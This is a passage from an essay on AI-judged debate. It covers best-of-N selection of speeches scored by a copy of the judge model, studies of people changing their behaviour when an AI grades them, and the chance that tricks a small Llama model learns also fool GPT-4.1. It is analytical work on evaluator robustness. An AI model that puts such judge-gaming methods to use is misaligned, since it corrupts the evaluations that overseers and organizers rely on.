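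A debater with a copy of the judge wouldn't need an opponent. They could have a language model draft 50 versions of a speech, score each with the copy, and use the one that scores highest. This method, called best-of-N selection, would suit the written submissions in Hanson's format. The selected speech might be clearer, or it might merely appeal to that judge model for irrelevant reasons.

Experiments in other settings have found that people change their behavior when they expect an AI to judge them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies, most of them about applying for jobs or college, with 13,342 participants in total. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI to assess them rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 out of 7, versus 5.59 for those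 who expected a person) and less intuitive. They also believed more strongly that the assessor would value analytical qualities.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images and told each person that either ChatGPT or a human would grade the captions. The top 30% of captions for each image earned a $1 bonus. People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, and spent less time on each. They pasted in text for 20.1% of captions, compared with 10.4% for people who expected a human grader, which suggests that they used outside help more often. Both ChatGPT and human graders rated their captions lower in quality than the other group's captions of the same length.

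These people were guessing what an AI would like, and they could guess wrong. ChatGPT rated the captions written for it 6.05 out of 9 on average, and those written for a human 6.32. Neither study involved debaters or let people practice with the judge. Debaters who got a score after every round could correct their guesses, so they might adapt better than these participants did.

An organizer could make this harder by judging the competition with a different model from the one debaters practice with. But if a small Llama model can learn tricks that also fool GPT-4.1, some of what debaters learn may work on the new judge too. A human opponent who recognizes a trick has the same reason as Bob to expose it, but has no chance to if the debater who uses it speaks last. Spectators at a human debate also hear every speech, whereas researchers can throw away Bob's critiques after training.
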